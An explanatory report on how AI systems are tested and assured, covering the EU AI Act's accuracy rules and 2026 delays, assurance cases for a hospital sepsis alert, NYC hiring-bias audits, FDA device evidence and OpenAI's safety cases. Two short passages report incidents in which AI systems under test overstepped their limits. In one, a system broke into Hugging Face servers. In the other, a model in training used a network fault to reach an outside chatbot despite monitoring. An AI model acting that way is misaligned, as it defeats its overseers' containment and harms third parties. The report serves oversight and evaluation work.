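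The gap in standards affects who checks a system as well as how. Without a full set of cited standards or common specifications, providers of face recognition software and manufacturers of some products can't choose self-assessment. Providers of recruitment software can still assess it themselves, whether or not standards exist.

### Is "appropriate" accuracy an empty requirement?

Article 15 sets no minimum figures. A critic could say that this makes the requirement empty, since the seller of the recruitment software chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and declares that the software has passed. The seller could have required the software to find only 50% of qualified applicants and still called that appropriate.

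The argument against a fixed accuracy threshold is that the right level depends on the use. Recital 74 to the Act ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose. Under a legal minimum of 95% accuracy, for example, the program that never warns of sepsis would have passed and the recruitment software would have failed. The sepsis program would fail a minimum sensitivity requirement, but recruitment software could meet one by shortlisting everybody.

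This is a good argument against one number for all systems, but a much weaker one against separate numbers for narrow uses or a rule about which figures to report. Article 15 allows for both, because it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

"Appropriate" also leaves open whose losses count. An employer with 320 qualified people on its shortlist may hardly care about the 80 it missed, but each of those 80 lost a chance of a job. A seller that sets its threshold to please its customers will tend to underestimate that harm. The Act does require the seller to consider applicants' fundamental rights, but it doesn't specify how much weight they should get.

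A regulator can read the seller's reasons for the threshold, compare them with the test reports and judge them inadequate, so the requirement does constrain sellers. A seller that set a threshold of only 50% would have to defend that choice in writing. But sellers won't know how strict an "appropriate" threshold has to be until regulators or courts have ruled on real cases.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

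The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for regulated products. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, but some accounts give a June date because Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved the text on 29 June.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
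| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws already give equal protection and AI Act duties can be limited |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to Annex III systems, including recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products, such as the sepsis alert |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

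The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: neither the standards nor the national authorities that will supervise companies and designate notified bodies were ready on time. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay doesn't reduce those demands.

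She is right about most of the testing duties. The amendment didn't change Articles 9, 13 or 15, so the seller will have to produce nearly the same evidence, sixteen months later. But the new rule on sensitive data and the wider scope for real-world testing change what companies can test. The planned limits on duties that overlap with product law could also reduce the burden on medical device makers, depending on what the Commission decides.

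The extra time helps companies if the standards are ready in time. Most were still unfinished in October 2026, so companies may have only a few months to apply them before December 2027. The new dates are fixed and won't move automatically if the standards are late again.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system that is already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, a company that lawfully puts one unit on the market before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model. If the recruitment software's seller launches in November 2027, it can sell the same design to private employers for years without meeting these testing duties. It would also have a reason not to make a major improvement, even one that helped the software find more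 qualified disabled applicants, because a significant design change would make all the duties apply.

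## From test results to a justified claim

The hospital has some good results and some bad ones, and must decide whether to buy the alert. Neither NIST's framework nor the AI Act settles that question. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers get from test results to a decision with an assurance case, usually called a safety case when the claim is about safety.

### Claims and defeaters

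*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of claims. The lowest claims rest on concrete evidence such as test results, and each level supports the one above, up to a single claim that the system is acceptable for its intended use. Under the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), the argument must also state its assumptions.

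A good case includes the doubts that could defeat it, which engineers call defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) gives an example from the case for a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The defeater is that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the radar and machine learning system, so some failures might be impossible to predict or prevent. Engineers can answer a defeater with more evidence or a narrower claim.

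They can also dismiss the doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for dismissing it, the assumptions behind that reason and the damage the doubt could do to the argument. If the hospital dismisses a worry about late lab results because its laboratory is quick, it should reopen the question if the laboratory later loses half its staff.

### The hospital's case

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems with bodies, recommends that the top claim specify the exact version of the system, its tasks and operating conditions, and the acceptable level of risk. The hospital's top claim might be that version 3 of the alert, set to the brochure's threshold, gives nurses on the main site's adult wards useful warning of sepsis without too many false alarms.

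Suppose that before testing, the hospital set five minimum requirements and decided to count each as met only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above the minimum.

| Minimum requirement | Evidence | Main doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of half of all cases before treatment | 27 of 60 in the silent run (33% to 58%) | Too few cases | Unsettled |
| At most two false alarms a day | 111 in three months, or 1.2 a day | Winter may be worse | Met |
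| Finds two-thirds of cases in each group | 120 of 160 in group A (68% to 81%) and 20 of 40 in group B (35% to 65%), in the seller's archive | This hospital's patients may differ | Not met for group B |
| Nurses respond promptly to half of alerts | 18 of 25 (52% to 86%) | Observers may have worked only by day | Met, perhaps only by day |
| Finds 60% of cases when lab results are two hours late | 92 of 200 in altered archive records (39% to 53%) | Results may rarely be late here | Not met |

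The top claim therefore fails as written. The hospital could keep part of it by limiting it to periods when lab results arrive on time, as long as the screen shows nurses when results are late. For group B, the hospital could keep its existing checks and tell nurses not to be reassured by the absence of an alert. The case should also list the changes that would require the hospital to review it again, such as a new version of the software.

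### What the hospital can say

Suppose the silent run also showed that the alert flagged 42 of the 60 patients with sepsis, 15 of them after treatment had begun. It flagged 36 of the 48 sepsis patients in group A and 6 of the 12 in group B. Together with the seller's results, this evidence supports only some descriptions of the product.

| Wording | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "96% accurate" | Only in the seller's archive, where a program that never raised an alert would score 98% |
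| "Finds 70% of cases at this hospital, fewer in group B" | Yes, with an interval of 57% to 80%, if late alerts count |
| "Warns of 70% of cases before treatment" | No, the figure is 45% |
| "Works equally well for all patients" | No |
| "Catches sepsis that nurses would miss" | Unknown, because nobody compared the alerts with what nurses had noticed |
| "Saves lives" | Unknown, because there has been no trial |

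Even the second wording needs care, because "fewer in group B" depends mostly on the seller's archive. The hospital's own 12 cases in group B are too few to establish a gap.

A single hospital could easily get some of the missing results, but not all of them. The main site has about 20 sepsis cases a month, and about 4 of those would be in group B if its patients resemble the seller's.

| Missing result | What it would take |
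|---|---|
| How often lab results are late | A search of the laboratory's log, probably a few days' work |
| How nurses respond at night | A month or two of observation |
| Whether outsiders can identify training records | The seller's list of those records, and a specialist to run the attack |
| Share of timely warnings, to within 5 points | About 380 cases, or 19 months of silent running |
| Sensitivity in group B, to within 5 points | About 385 cases, or eight years at this site |
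| Effect on time to the first antibiotic | A trial with 500 sepsis patients, or 25 months, and longer if it assigns whole wards |
| Effect on deaths | A trial with 5,200 sepsis patients, or almost 22 years |

The hospital should start with the log and the night shifts, because either could change its decision within weeks. Eight similar hospitals could combine their records to settle the question about group B in a year. Only a large group of hospitals could run the trial that measures deaths.

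### Why one score is not enough

Managers often want a single number. A buyer's guide might score the sepsis alert out of ten, giving it 9.6 for accuracy, 9 each for security, privacy and ease of use, and 5 for detection in group B. The average is 8.3, which suggests a good product. But raising security to 10 would offset a drop to 4 for detection in group B, even though better security does not help the patients whose sepsis the alert misses.

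Separate minimum requirements avoid this, but they can reject good products. A good product with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing all five. The hospital should therefore keep its list of minimums short and make each test large enough to be dependable. It can still use an overall score to choose between products that meet every minimum.

Combining several tests of the same property can also mislead. The alert found 70% of cases in both the archive and the silent run, and pooling the results gives 182 of 260, which narrows the margin of error to 5.6 points. But if both tests counted only cases that doctors had diagnosed, both left out undiagnosed patients, and the margin of error doesn't account for that omission. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such shared causes of failure.

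### Setting the threshold first

A seller who can choose what to report after seeing the results can make a poor product look adequate. Suppose the alert's true rate of timely warning is 45%, below the required 50%. In a three-month run with 60 cases, the alert has about a 26% chance of reaching 50% by luck. If the seller does four such runs and reports only the best, the chance that the reported result meets the requirement rises to about 70%.

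The seller could also try different groups of patients or different definitions of a timely warning. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk in hiring software, where an auditor might choose the data or models that produce the most flattering figures, a practice researchers call "discrimination-hacking".

To prevent it, the hospital and the seller should write down the measure, the threshold, the patients and the number of runs before testing begins, and leave a dated copy with somebody else. The seller then has to report every run. The hospital's rule about confidence intervals also helps, because the alert would need at least 38 timely warnings in 60 cases to pass. A product with a true rate of 45% would pass only about 0.3% of the time. But a product with a true rate of 60% would still fail about two times in three, so a strict rule needs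 a run with more cases to be fair to the seller.

### Who should test

The developer has to test the system to fix faults, and internal reviewers can check that testing, but both have a stake in the product. Outside assessors are the most independent but usually have the least access.

How much access an outside assessor needs depends on the claim. An assessor who can submit records and read the alerts can measure sensitivity. Checking for contamination also requires the list of training patients, and checking the labels requires the original notes. Checking a claim about nurses requires time on the ward. In every case, the assessor should choose the test cases and be free to publish a bad result.

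Taylor (2026), who helped establish the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that his team had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading AI companies. He also describes an incident in which a system running OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in, but OpenAI took another five days to realise that its own test was the cause.

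Taylor wants Congress to pay for teams of evaluators inside the companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the companies would fund, but Taylor objects that this would put measurement inside the institutions being measured. Taylor now runs an AI company, so he has a stake in this, but his objection is sound because an assessor who depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

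OpenAI has begun to give outside assessors access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements cover secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. This is much better access than most assessors get, but OpenAI is still hosting its own assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* makes the wider criticism that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules leaves most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions for others to build.

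### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent "bias audit" done within the past year. The audit reports the rate at which the tool selected applicants from each sex and racial group or, if the tool scores applicants, the rate at which each group scored above the median. It then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

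US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark. The audits also don't measure whether the tool chose the right people, so a tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1. The recruitment software that missed 40% of qualified disabled applicants could also have ratios close to 1, because the law doesn't cover disability and the audit doesn't record who was qualified.

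Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports, up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because employers have a lot of latitude to decide whether the law covers their software. However, the law requires a new audit every year for tools still in use, and the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

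In 83% of the audits they found, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. The ratio for women would fall to 0.53 if all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, and rise to 1.2 if all 50 were women whom it selected. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

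Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records. In at least one case, an auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when details were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. It also reports that the city had received two complaints in two years,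 which is unsurprising because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a blog that reposted the Comptroller's announcement, reports that the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI.

New York City has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the audits the law requires, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

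### What medical device makers publish

US regulators review medical devices before sale, but the public evidence is still thin. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) counts the AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices |
|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 |
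| Linked to a registered trial | 34 |
| Trial results posted | 12 |
| Trial results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 |
| Tested mainly on outcomes such as death or serious illness | 3 |

Companies led 32 of the 34 trials. Nine of the 34 reported results by group, and none reported them by language, so the trials would not help a hospital worried about group B.

These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that began after a device was on sale. Companies may also have given the FDA evidence that isn't public, though hospitals can't use that evidence.

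*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public summaries for 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries gave the device's sensitivity, and 6% gave its positive predictive value. Almost half didn't describe the study design, and 9% reported a check for bias. Published studies do slightly better. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting* covers 545 studies of commercial radiology software, and 77 of them (14%) gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the results for that group.

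Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives more than carelessness. Most devices reach the US market by showing they are "substantially equivalent" to an older device, which may itself have had little testing. Investors reward clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it helps patients. A company that pays for a trial therefore risks a bad result for little commercial gain.

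### OpenAI's safety cases

AI developers have recently begun to use safety cases for their own models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a developer should not continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model without structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigor of those in aviation will be difficult.

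By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and weak evidence can stop training or delay a release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

That Japanese report also describes an incident that shows why the wording of a safety claim matters. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. It would have been true to claim that OpenAI detected breaches quickly, but false to claim that it stopped them quickly. OpenAI can now halt a model's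 output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time someone takes to give the order. The company says its systems now also stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

### Do these regimes become checklists?

One objection is that organisations will learn to produce the paperwork without learning anything about the system. Local Law 144 is good evidence for this, because an audit of randomly generated scores has the required tables but reveals nothing about the software.

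Supporters of TEVV-Athlon reply that an evaluation avoids this if it starts from the organisation's objectives instead of a list of tests. Marks bases this argument on long experience of risk assessments but offers no data. New York's failure doesn't prove him right, because a clearer objective would not have fixed the law's other faults, such as weak enforcement and missing data.

Assurance cases start from an objective, but they can also become a formality. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when a fire destroyed one over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. *Defeater Cards* warns of similar problems, such as engineers raising trivial doubts only to dismiss them, and numerical confidence scores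 that create an illusion of rigour.

Checklists also help by prompting people to report things they would otherwise leave out. The FDA recommended better monitoring for bias in 2021. Lin and colleagues found that the share of devices with a reported bias check rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards. The recommendation may not have caused the rise, and over the same period the share reporting safety results fell from 37% to 13%. Gerchick and colleagues want New York's audits to have a fixed format and a central public collection, so that people can find and compare them.

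The hospital can combine the two approaches by choosing what to test based on its objective and reporting the counts on a fixed form. Researchers could compare the approaches by planting known faults in several systems, randomly assigning teams to use a standard checklist or an objectives-first method, and counting the faults each team finds.

Until a hospital has results like that, it can ask how often an assessor's work has led to a product being rejected or delayed, or to a narrower claim. An assessor who has never failed a product may have seen only good products, but the hospital should still ask to see the ones that came closest to failing.
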